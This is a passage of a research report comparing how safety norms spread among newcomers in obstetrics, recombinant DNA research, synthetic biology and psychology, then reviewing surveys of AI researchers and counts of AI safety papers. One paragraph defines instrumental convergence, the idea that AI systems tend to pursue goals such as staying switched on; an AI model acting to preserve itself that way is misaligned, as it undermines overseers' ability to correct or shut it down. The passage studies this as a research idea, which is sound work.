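They concluded that residency programs had only a small effect. The overall complication rate was 9.4%, and the rates for programs at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by about 1 percentage point. If the programs' effects follow a bell curve, the top and bottom fifths would differ by about 2 points, compared with 3.3 in the earlier study. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the studies covered different patients and counted different complications.

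Part of the remaining difference is probably noise. Kissel and Roy checked for this by randomly reassigning births to programs 500 times, and the real programs differed more than the random ones. But this method splits up each doctor's patients, so it can't distinguish programs that train doctors differently from programs that happen to have a few unusual graduates. Some programs had as few as ten doctors in the data. Kissel and Roy also did not try to separate what a program teaches from whom it attracts.

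*The Formation and Evolution of Physician Treatment Styles* similarly found that residency programs explained less than 4% of the variation in how often Florida obstetricians performed cesarean sections. Training may well have a lasting effect on obstetricians, but the original ranking probably made that effect look larger than it is.

### How long the differences last

Asch and colleagues combined doctors with very different amounts of experience, so their ranking does not show how long an effect of training lasts. Epstein, Nicholson and Asch (2013), in *The Production of and Market for New Physicians' Skill*, followed 1,864 new obstetricians in the same two states from their first year of practice. Doctors in the best quarter that year still had fewer complications than those in the worst quarter at least 15 years later, although the gap had narrowed.

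The differences between individual doctors lasted, and they could come from talent, training or their first job. About half of the doctors who started in the best or worst quarter were still in the same quarter the following year. From the sixth year on, between 32% and 39% were still in that quarter, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

The first job seems to matter a good deal. When Epstein and colleagues included each doctor's first hospital in their model, that hospital accounted for 58% to 76% of the explained variation, and the doctor's own first-year record for only 2% to 11%. Most of the doctors never changed hospitals, so this partly reflects where they were still working. A new obstetrician could keep the same habits for 15 years because the same colleagues kept reinforcing them.

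The effect of training, which may fade, is clearer in doctors' spending. In 2014 Chen and colleagues, then at George Washington University, published a study of whether doctors who trained in high-spending regions went on to spend more in their own practices. According to the American Medical Association's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns*, the study covered 2,851 primary care physicians and 491,948 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. AJMC's *Residency Has Lasting Effect on Spending Habits of Doctors* reports that, among doctors practicing in high-spending regions, those who had also trained in one spent $1,926 more per patient each year than those who had trained in a low-spending region. Doctors who trained in high-spending regions tended to keep spending more even after moving to cheaper ones.

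The Hospitalist (2015) notes that the difference was gone among doctors with 16 years of practice and that the study does not establish causation. The effect of training may have worn off, or residencies in different regions may have been more alike when the most experienced doctors trained.

In *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020) compared how well 2,714 internists recognized when a patient was better off with less care, at the end of residency and a decade later. All had moved to a new region after training. Those who moved to regions where doctors provide more services became less able to recognize such cases. Internists who like to intervene may have preferred those regions, but the study compared their later ability with what they had shown before the move.

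Some AI safety norms resemble this kind of restraint more than they resemble avoiding a hemorrhage. If colleagues can weaken a doctor's restraint, a student whose advisor taught them to withhold dangerous details may lose that habit in some workplaces.

### Harms that are harder to count

Complications are common enough to reveal small differences between groups of doctors. In a simple comparison, about 1,500 births in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between complication rates of 10.3% and 13.6%. If complications were 100 times rarer and the proportional gap stayed the same, each group would need about 170,000 births. An average new obstetrician in Epstein and colleagues' data delivered 120 babies a year, so one doctor would need about 13 years to deliver enough babies for one group in the first comparison, and more than 1,400 years in the second. Serious AI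 incidents are so rare for any one researcher that nobody could rank advisors by comparing incident rates.

Complications in childbirth are visible, and one doctor usually oversees the delivery. Harm from an AI system may go unnoticed, or appear only after thousands of people have used it. Hundreds of people may have built the system, so an investigator might never be able to trace a failure to one person's decision to skip a test, let alone to whoever trained that person.

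The same features affect how people learn. At a complication rate of 12%, an obstetrician with 120 deliveries a year sees about 14 complications, enough to notice a problem with their technique. An AI researcher can skip a safety test for years and see nothing go wrong. The researcher is more like the Texas Tech students, who took their success with a few hundred milligrams as evidence that 10 grams would be safe.

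For AI, it is probably more practical to count precautions, such as running a required test or reporting a near-miss, than to count harms. Texas Tech's safety inspectors already did something like this. They frequently found violations in the chemistry laboratories and reported them to the professors and the department chair, but often nobody fixed them. The inspectors could not close a laboratory, and their office was part of facilities management. After the explosion, the university moved the office under the vice president for research, who controls internal research money.

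## How recombinant DNA research, synthetic biology and psychology spread new norms

Texas Tech gave its safety inspectors more influence by moving them closer to research money. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used money to back safety rules for a whole field. It could withhold grants from researchers who ignored the rules on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. Synthetic biologists and psychologists have since tried to teach new norms while their fields were growing or changing quickly. Synthetic biologists, who design organisms from genetic parts, used a student competition. Psychologists relied mostly on journals and volunteers, many of them young.

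### A student describes her laboratory's plans

Molecular biology grew quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, and some of its leaders had come from physics, chemistry and mathematics. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls how casually people in the field handled germs. Microbiologists were trained to scrub the bench and their hands after spilling a drop of virus culture, but many molecular biologists had received only rudimentary safety training. Even in advanced laboratories, people worked with viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with a cotton plug for protection.

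In the spring of 1971, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the group, wondered whether the virus's DNA would reproduce inside bacteria. That June she described the plans at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist there, was alarmed and telephoned Berg. *E. coli*, the bacterium most laboratories used, lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that tumor genes might end up there.

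A student talked openly about Berg's planned experiment, and a fairly junior scientist objected to it. Berg, a senior professor, then asked other scientists what they thought and postponed the experiment because he could not be certain that he and his staff would be safe.

Berg had the standing to stop many more experiments than the one Pollack could stop. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and several worried biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to act. Its president turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg and a small group that included James Watson published a letter in *Science* that asked everyone to pause recombinant DNA research until an international meeting could assess the hazards.

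### Why the pause held

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". This probably means only that nobody heard of a violation, since a secret experiment would have left little trace. Still, the pause seems to have held remarkably well, given that no law required it.

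The field was small, which helped. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Fredrickson sets the final scene in the center's chapel, which was big enough to hold molecular biologists from many of the world's leading laboratories. People in a group this size tend to know each other, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to face the others.

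Biologists also had little to gain from violating the pause. They would have done the experiments to publish them, and publishing would have revealed what they had done. And the pause lasted only about seven months, so most people lost little by waiting.

NIH funding explains less about the pause than about what came afterwards. During the pause, the NIH had no rules to enforce. But biologists already depended on its grants, and panels of other biologists judged their applications, so they had reason to care what leading colleagues thought of them. The scientists at Asilomar agreed, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict rules, and the NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976, two years after Berg's letter. The NIH could then withhold support, and it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. From then on, it is nearly impossible to tell how many researchers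 accepted the norm and how many just wanted to keep their grants.

The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice, P3 required a laboratory under negative air pressure, and P4 involved airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. The guidelines also assigned a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. For EK2, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

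A newcomer could therefore look up exactly what an experiment required, whereas the students at Texas Tech had only a vague idea that they should make "very small amounts" of explosive. Unlike most safety norms, a weakened bacterium also still protects people when a newcomer is clumsy or badly taught.

*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the history of these guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves. But a government agency wrote the final rules and paid for most of the research, which is unusual for self-regulation. Scientists also had reason to fear stricter rules. After Asilomar, Congress and state legislatures debated bills to control the research, and opponents went to court to have it banned altogether. Congress passed none of the bills, though a federal law remained possible for several years.

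Researchers also never had to keep following the norm as it became more demanding. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, as many scientists had expected, and the NIH could relax its rules. If the evidence had pointed the other way, researchers would have had to accept tighter limits year after year while competitors abroad decided whether to do the same. We can't tell from this episode whether researchers would have accepted those limits.

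### What the Asilomar scientists left out

Critics of Asilomar argue that the scientists defined the danger too narrowly. The guidelines focused on containment, which protects against microbes that infect laboratory staff or escape by accident. Containment doesn't stop someone from making a dangerous organism on purpose, or address whether people should alter human genes at all. Grace notes in a case study of the conference that the group that designed the guidelines was mostly scientists. Their experience running laboratories may explain why they focused on making laboratories safer.

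Berg had heard concerns beyond laboratory safety. Fredrickson describes a dinner in 1970 where Berg met Leon Kass, who soon afterwards published a widely read article on the social consequences of the new biology. The two later exchanged letters about their conversation. Narrowing the question had an advantage, because 150 people could settle laboratory precautions in four days and might never have agreed on the ethics. But people who learn a norm from a rulebook learn only what it covers, so biologists trained under these rules would have learned about accidents and not about the social consequences of their work.

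### Misuse is rarely discussed in ordinary laboratories

Surveys taken decades later suggest that the gap is still there. They cover *dual-use* research, which could help people but could also be used to do harm. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) surveyed 127 people at a prestigious US university who alter DNA or RNA in living things. To keep the survey short, most participants answered questions about only one type of risk: a laboratory accident, deliberate misuse of biological material, or the publication of information that could help others cause harm. Each group had fewer than 40 people.

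Greene and colleagues asked participants how often a typical researcher in their community *should* consider the risk, and how often they did so themselves. The table shows how many said they considered the risk at least as often as they thought a typical researcher should.

| Risk | Professors who met their own standard | Students, postdocs and staff who did | Share of participants with any training |
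|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 | 70% |
| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 | 13% |
| Dangerous information | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 | 7% |

Students, postdocs and staff most often answered that they had never or almost never considered misuse or dangerous information in connection with their own laboratory. Most participants also said these subjects never or almost never came up at laboratory meetings, where newcomers might otherwise learn that colleagues care about them.

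Apathy doesn't seem to be the main reason, since 93% of participants asked about dangerous information felt at least some unofficial responsibility to consider it, compared with 71% of those asked about accidents. Participants felt most responsible for the risk they had the least training in. But only seven thought career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of these risks, and most thought such pressures discouraged it.

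Many of them may be right that their own work is harmless. Most worked with fairly low-risk organisms, and 71 of 91 answers rated the harm their laboratory could do as none or small. But someone who has never thought about misuse is badly placed to judge this. Greene and colleagues point out that dangerous information can come from work without dangerous germs, such as a computer model of how a virus functions.

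The survey also suggests that advisors should raise the subject early. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the burden of dealing with dangerous information at 2.4 while designing a study and 3.3 while writing it up. An advisor can ask about misuse before a student has put any work into a project. By the time a journal editor can ask, the student has spent years on it.

This evidence comes from a small sample at one university, but researchers elsewhere have found much the same. In Switzerland, according to *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, scientists who worked with agents such as influenza viruses talked about misuse regularly. Those in other areas thought awareness of misuse was low among their colleagues and students, and even among biosafety officers. Graduate students said their courses had covered research integrity and biosafety but not misuse. *Negotiating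 the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites studies from eight countries, including Kenya, Israel and Ukraine, that found little awareness among practicing life scientists.

This evidence shows that a field can have a famous safety norm and strict laboratory rules while most of its junior members have barely thought about a closely related danger. It doesn't prove that the Asilomar scientists caused the gap. Accidents are easier to teach about than misuse because they happen, while most biologists will never see anyone misuse their work.

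### A safety form for every team

The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, or iGEM, reaches people before they join a synthetic biology laboratory. Student teams engineer organisms for uses such as diagnosing a disease or cleaning up pollution. Bao reports in *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management* that iGEM grew from 5 teams in 2004 to 353 in 2019, or about 33% a year. In 2023 it had 397 teams and more than 8,000 participants. It has over 75,000 alumni, many of whom first encountered synthetic biology there.

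iGEM projects became riskier as they became more ambitious, and there was no coherent international system for assessing their risks. *Designing Safety Policies to Meet Evolving Needs* (McNamara, Lightfoot and colleagues, 2014) describes how iGEM worked with a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to design its own screening. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $520,000 over three years, partly to hire more safety staff (Open Philanthropy, *iGEM synthetic biology safety and security*, 2016). That is about $27 a year for each participant in the 2019 competition, although volunteers on iGEM's safety committee also do much of the safety work.

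Every team must fill in a safety form, identifying its project's risks and explaining how it is managing them. According to iGEM's *Competition/Deliverables/Safety Forms* (2021), a team that doesn't provide the information on time can be immediately disqualified and referred to a conduct committee. iGEM's *Competition/Deliverables/Safety Forms* (2018) encourages students to complete the forms themselves instead of leaving them to instructors. That seems wise, because whoever fills in the form has to think about the answers.

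According to a presentation published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2020), a safety committee reviews the forms, checks the genetic parts that teams use and has the final say on safety. Some members are government specialists. The Public Health Agency of Canada (2026) says that committee members spend the year before the final event reviewing forms and writing guidance, then deal with any problems that the judges flag. Teams can also gain from being careful, since the medal criteria include responsibility and there are special awards for biosafety.

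This arrangement suits a fast-growing group whose members soon move on, because the organizers can keep the norm going even if every team member is new. A student whose instructor has never thought about misuse still has to fill in the form, and a specialist still reads it.

The main weakness is that the committee relies on what teams tell it, as acknowledged in the 2018 instructions: "If you don't tell us, we don't know." Adoption could also be symbolic, with a team writing whatever the committee wants to read and running its experiments as before.

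As iGEM's safety requirements developed, more teams reported on safety and their risk assessments generally improved. We would expect this even if nobody had become more careful, because teams have to provide the information to compete. These changes also show only what students do during the competition. An iGEM graduate who later joins a laboratory where nobody mentions misuse could adopt that laboratory's norms, just as the medical professors followed their departments instead of their training.

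A researcher could test whether the habit lasts by surveying people who competed shortly before and shortly after iGEM introduced its screening, and asking if they have ever assessed their current work for misuse. Comparing alumni from the same universities would remove some differences between teams. A comparison with other biologists would be much less informative, because students who spend a summer engineering bacteria for a competition were probably unusual before they competed.

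### A crisis that psychologists had been through before

*Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology* (Lakens, 2025) compares two crises of confidence among psychologists. In the first, during the 1960s and 1970s, critics objected to experiments that deceived or distressed people, such as Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience. They also complained that hardly anyone repeated published experiments to check the results.

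The complaints about ethics changed what psychologists did. NIH staff worked to extend review boards from medical research to the social sciences. The American Psychological Association wrote its own ethical principles because it believed outsiders would otherwise impose a review system on psychologists. The complaints about replication led to sensible proposals, such as giving replications priority in journals, but researchers still had little incentive to replicate studies.

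This comparison is useful because it involves the same field in the same years. An ethics board could stop a study, but nobody could make a psychologist repeat one. The public reaction also differed. In 1972 the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and failed replications caused no comparable outrage.

The second crisis began in 2011, when a psychologist published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense the future. Most readers concluded that the usual methods were flawed. A large team then repeated 100 published studies and reported in 2015 that only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result in the same direction.

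Reformers promoted two practices in particular. *Preregistration* means publicly recording hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to present an unexpected result as a prediction. *Open data* means posting the data so that others can check the results. Both practices require researchers to show more of their work, so they belong with the norm of openness rather than restraint.

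### How far open science has spread

The uptake of transparent research practices in psychology looks very different depending on which journals are studied. For *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology*, Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2024) drew random samples of articles and tried to open every preregistration and data set those articles mentioned. *A Methodological Metamorphosis* covers 15,634 articles in six leading journals.

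| Articles | Year | Preregistered | Open data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All psychology journals | 2014–2017 | 2% | 2% |
| All psychology journals | 2022 | 7% | 14% |
| 50 journals with the highest impact factors | 2022 | 14% | 16% |
| Six leading journals | 2024 | 40% | 73% |

The sample in the last row is two years later than the 2022 samples, and Hardwicke and colleagues were strict about broken links and data "available on request". But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 16% and 73%. The norm probably took hold in a few places and spread slowly elsewhere. A student who reads only the six leading journals will therefore think data sharing is much more common than a student who reads more widely will.

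Eminent researchers haven't always adopted new norms early. *Identifying the 50 most productive researchers in top-tier, broad-scope educational psychology journals* found that only eight of these researchers' studies, or 1.38%, were preregistered.

Rewards seem to help spread open practices. *Psychological Science* gives authors a badge for them. *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics* found that 39% of the journal's 2015 papers had open data but only 2% were preregistered. A follow-up, *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics: Five years later*, found that both practices had risen sharply. They were more common there than in a comparable journal without badges, and the difference was largest for preregistration. Selection may explain part of this, since authors who already preregister have a reason to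 send their papers to the journal that rewards it.

A badge also can't guarantee that preregistration does what reformers hoped. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) examined 300 preregistered studies and found that the plans often lacked detail and that researchers frequently departed from them without saying so. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had just as many positive results and statistical errors, although the researchers had more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed.

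Lakens suggests a reason in a companion article, *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises*. Several psychologists had recently turned out to be frauds, and nobody was sure where sloppy analysis ended and fraud began, so researchers wanted to signal that they were honest. A vague preregistration does this almost as well as a detailed one and takes less work.

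There is better evidence that psychologists changed how they run their studies. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025) analyzed 240,355 articles published between 2004 and 2024. Barely statistically significant results, which are the least likely to replicate, became less common in every branch of psychology. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* adds that the typical social psychology study had 80 to 100 participants for much of the decade before 2014 and now has about 250.

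Faking 150 extra participants is much harder than writing a vague plan. But recruiting people online also became easier in these years, so sample sizes would probably have grown somewhat without any crisis. Meeting the new standards still doesn't clearly help a researcher's career, since researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to publish the weakest results by this measure. Bogdan attributes about two thirds of that pattern to their preference for expensive and subtle topics.

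### What juniors can and cannot start

Skubera, Korbmacher and colleagues (2025), in *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology*, counted 187 projects to promote open research. Of these, 87 were community projects, such as networks and working groups, which they say usually come from the bottom up, for example from students and early-career researchers. They didn't count how many founders were junior, so the number shows a lot of grassroots activity but not how much of it junior researchers started.

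Before the crisis, a junior researcher could do little alone. It seemed practically impossible for any one scientist to publish a replication of a classic study that many people privately doubted, so around 2006 Lakens's doctoral supervisor suggested that a committee of respected scientists should repeat such studies. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce a famous finding that thinking about old age makes people walk more slowly, one reviewer kept opposing their paper wherever they sent it. It finally appeared in 2012 in *PLOS One*, which publishes sound studies whether or not they are novel.

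Some senior psychologists reacted angrily to replications, and one called the people doing them "shameless little bullies". Lakens reports that a decade later authors had become much less likely to publish a rebuttal when someone repeated their study. This change in what researchers expect and tolerate from each other is closer to a norm than a count of preregistrations is.

Established researchers changed their practices too. In *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, Ferguson, Littman and colleagues (2023) asked 782 social scientists who had finished their doctorates by 2009 when they first adopted an open practice. By 2010, 49% had done so, and by 2020, 87% had. The share who have ever adopted a practice can only rise, and respondents gave these dates from memory. Still, those who had adopted a practice had usually kept it up in their latest project. The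 survey doesn't show who persuaded them, and some may only have been meeting a journal's new requirements.

The average junior researcher was not a reformer. In *The struggle to make transparency mainstream*, Brohmer and Hoffmann (2025) note that doctoral students in the same survey reported using open practices 20% less than published authors did. They also examined 379 studies in 91 psychology dissertations from two German-speaking universities. The average study used about 10% of the open practices available to it in 2018 and 36% in 2022.

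Brohmer and Hoffmann chose the two departments because they expected them to differ. A representative of the open science group at one said that most or all researchers there probably used these practices, while the representative at the other said up to half did. The dissertations from the two departments showed no significant difference. People who campaign for a norm spend much of their time with others who hold it, and may easily overestimate how far it has spread. AI safety advocates could make the same mistake about their own companies.

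Brohmer and Hoffmann also surveyed 59 of the students who wrote the dissertations. Students who scored one point higher on a seven-point scale of enthusiasm for open science had about 7 percentage points more use of open practices, as did those who scored one point higher on confidence that they had the time and means. Encouragement from a supervisor made no difference once attitudes and confidence were taken into account. As with the Dutch survey on research integrity, that adjustment could hide a real influence, because students whose supervisors encouraged them felt more able to use open practices, and those who felt more able used them more. The sample is too small to be sure of this, and the students were recalling events from years earlier.

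If the indirect route is real, supervisors help most by giving practical help. But some students go ahead without it. One of Brohmer's colleagues planned to preregister a study but didn't yet know how, and their supervisor didn't know what preregistration was.

Several universities now teach these practices to bachelor's and master's students, who can bring them into a laboratory where nobody else uses them. In the simple growth model, even a modest supply of newcomers who already hold a norm keeps it much more common in the long run. But a new doctoral student has little power over the group. *A registered report survey of open research practices in psychology departments* (Silverstein, Pennington and colleagues, 2024) found only small differences between career stages in the UK and Ireland, but consistent differences between researchers with and without institutional support.

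Mertz and Pollack needed Berg's support, and the NIH eventually backed Berg's norm. The young psychologists needed journals that would publish replications and reward open data. In both fields, junior researchers raised a problem that their seniors had overlooked or tolerated, and people who controlled money or publication then made the solution last.

### How AI compares

| | Recombinant DNA | Synthetic biology | Psychology |
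|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the norm | A young microbiologist's objection, then senior scientists | Competition organizers and outside specialists | Methodologists and early-career researchers |
| How newcomers meet it | Written containment levels for each type of experiment | A safety form that they fill in themselves | Courses, grassroots groups and journals |
| Enforcement | The NIH could withhold grants | Disqualification, medals and awards | Badges and some journals' requirements |
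| Measured change | No known breach of the 1974 pause, but few figures on daily practice | Better safety reporting during the competition | Modest growth in open practices overall, rapid growth in leading journals, larger samples |

AI resembles the molecular biology of Berg's day in some ways. It has taken in many people from other fields, who may never have learned to think about its hazards. A small number of companies train the most capable models, so the people who decide how to build and release them are also few enough to meet in one place.

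But those companies don't depend on one funder the way biologists depended on the NIH. They get their money from investors and customers, who may prefer a faster release. A company can also profit from a model without publishing how it built it, so it could break an agreed pause without others finding out. The 1974 moratorium would have been much harder to keep if biologists could have sold the results of secret experiments.

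University researchers are easier to reach because they need to publish. A conference could require a form like iGEM's and reject papers without one, but finding people to read the forms would be difficult. ICLR received about 49 times as many submissions in 2026 as iGEM had teams in 2023, and it already has trouble finding experienced reviewers. If nobody competent reads the answers, authors will soon learn that a bland paragraph is enough. A short checklist to identify the few papers that need a specialist would be more realistic, and Greene and colleagues recommend something similar for biology.

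Psychologists' methods should carry over best to safety practices that leave public evidence. Anyone could check whether a paper reports the results of a safety test, just as they can check whether it links to its data. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, discusses the project that repeated 100 psychology studies. AI researchers could do the same with a random sample of published safety tests. This would show how far to trust the tests and might embarrass people into doing them better. It is harder for outsiders to check whether someone has withheld a dangerous method, so badges would do little to encourage restraint.

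Restraint may depend more on conversations like the one Mertz had in 1971. She could tell strangers at a workshop about an experiment her laboratory hadn't yet done, and one of them saw a danger her group hadn't taken seriously enough. A young researcher at an AI company usually can't discuss unreleased work with outsiders, and may be especially reluctant to try after the dismissals at OpenAI.

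## What surveys and publications show about AI researchers

Surveys and published papers provide plenty of evidence about AI researchers' norms, but they show what researchers think and write much better than what they do.

### Knowing about safety and worrying about it

Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain AI safety ideas and how seriously they took the risk of catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, plus about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the survey.

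About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many knew little about the research on them. One basic idea is *instrumental convergence*, which holds that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23).

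Field suggests that some skepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with it. The correlation can't establish this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. A handful of safety researchers may also account for most of the correlation. There were probably only seven of them, since every average Field gives for their answers is a multiple of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example). On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that people overstate the risks averaged 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If they also averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged 1.2, those seven people would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference within either group. Most of the seven had probably chosen to join a safety fellowship, which people do because they are already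 concerned.

Field also ran a small experiment that is better suited to the question. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three contained warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only five minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for several years with an advisor.

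### What larger surveys have asked

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv to take a survey in the summer of 2024. About 7.6% started it, and the analysis covers 4,260 of them. Asked to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment or control. The most common answer, at 11%, was deliberate misuse by criminals and others.

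O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks in AI safety. But a question about people's greatest worry doesn't measure how many worry about those risks to a lesser degree. A 2023 survey asked researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Someone can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud. The same paper reports that the audience at a Harvard event about the danger gave an average of 50.5% on a similar question before the event began. The two questions differed in wording and were asked more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

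Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey wanted advanced AI to be open source, though the survey did not define the term. Two thirds also agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. These answers can conflict, since a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download has little control over how people use it. An advisor could sincerely teach both views and leave a student not knowing what to do about a dangerous model.

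About half of the respondents thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% compared with 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The people who worry and the people who want speed may be different, but expecting very powerful AI evidently doesn't simply make researchers cautious.

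Researchers at companies were more likely than other respondents to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and 7% of them were most worried about hype, compared with 4% of the others. Opinions on training data differed little, with 43% of company researchers and 47% of academics saying that companies should need explicit permission from the creators of text and images. As with advisors, people may have picked up these opinions at work or chosen an employer who shared them. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations, so the survey is a better guide to the opinions of academics than to those of the people who build the largest models.

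### Junior and senior researchers

Good comparisons of junior and senior researchers' views on risk are hard to find. O'Donovan and colleagues tested whether people's worries varied with their gender, sector and three general attitudes, but did not test for differences by seniority. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, only nine of whom worked at a leading AI company. Nearly all the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so the paper largely leaves out newcomers.

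Surveys can easily record seniority. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences of its own, had answers from 195 doctoral students and 54 full professors. Asking about seniority in a survey on testing or disclosure would allow at least a rough comparison between junior and senior researchers, and would help correct for who responds. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, says she ignored an invitation to one large survey and suspects that junior people, who get less email, are more likely to answer.

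A difference between juniors and seniors would still be hard to interpret. A 2026 survey might find, for example, that 60% of researchers who entered AI in 2016 would delay a release to finish testing, but only 40% of those who entered in 2024 would. People may become more careful with experience, which would be an effect of age or career stage. Or people who entered during the boom may have had less supervision and may never catch up, which would be a cohort effect.

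In 2034, the people who entered the field in 2024 will have as much experience as the 2016 group had in 2026. If 60% of the 2024 group would delay a release then, experience is the more likely explanation, unless something such as a serious accident has made everyone more careful. That would be a period effect, and the 2016 group should have become more careful too.

Even many surveys can't fully separate these effects, because the year of a survey equals the year someone entered the field plus their years in it. If people became steadily more careful with experience, the data would look the same as if everyone became more careful each year while each new cohort started out less careful than the last. To choose between these explanations, researchers need outside evidence, such as a sudden change right after an accident.

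The 2023 survey on extinction is part of a series that also ran in 2016, 2022 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The series can show how opinion in the field changes, but not whether individual researchers changed their minds.

### The growth of safety papers

Safety has become a far more popular research topic. A count published in 2026 covers 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: the safety of advanced AI; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

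| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The largest topic, with 657 papers, was *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 286 papers were on *red-teaming*, in which researchers attack a model to find its flaws, and 55 were on evaluating dangerous capabilities. These last two topics come closest to the norm of testing a model before release and together make up about 15% of the safety papers.

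A second search checked the papers' full text for safety organizations, training programs and funders. MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with mentors, was credited with the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). This ranking depends heavily on how credit was assigned. A training program got credit even if a paper only thanked it in the acknowledgments, while a company got credit only if its own staff led the work. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Company researchers often mentor or write with people outside their companies, so their influence on newcomers is probably larger than the first ranking suggests.

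Most of the growth comes from papers with no link to the listed organizations or funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. The list is incomplete, so some of the others surely came from university groups with a safety-minded professor. But many newcomers to the topic may have no colleague who specializes in it.

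Growth in the number of safety papers is evidence that researchers are paying more attention to safety, but not that they work more safely. Some authors may describe ordinary work as safety research because the topic is popular, and a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts would often mislabel that work as safety research. Researchers can also study safety carelessly. A red-teaming paper counts the same whether its authors described a new attack before warning the affected companies or waited for a fix.

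### What authors write when conferences require it

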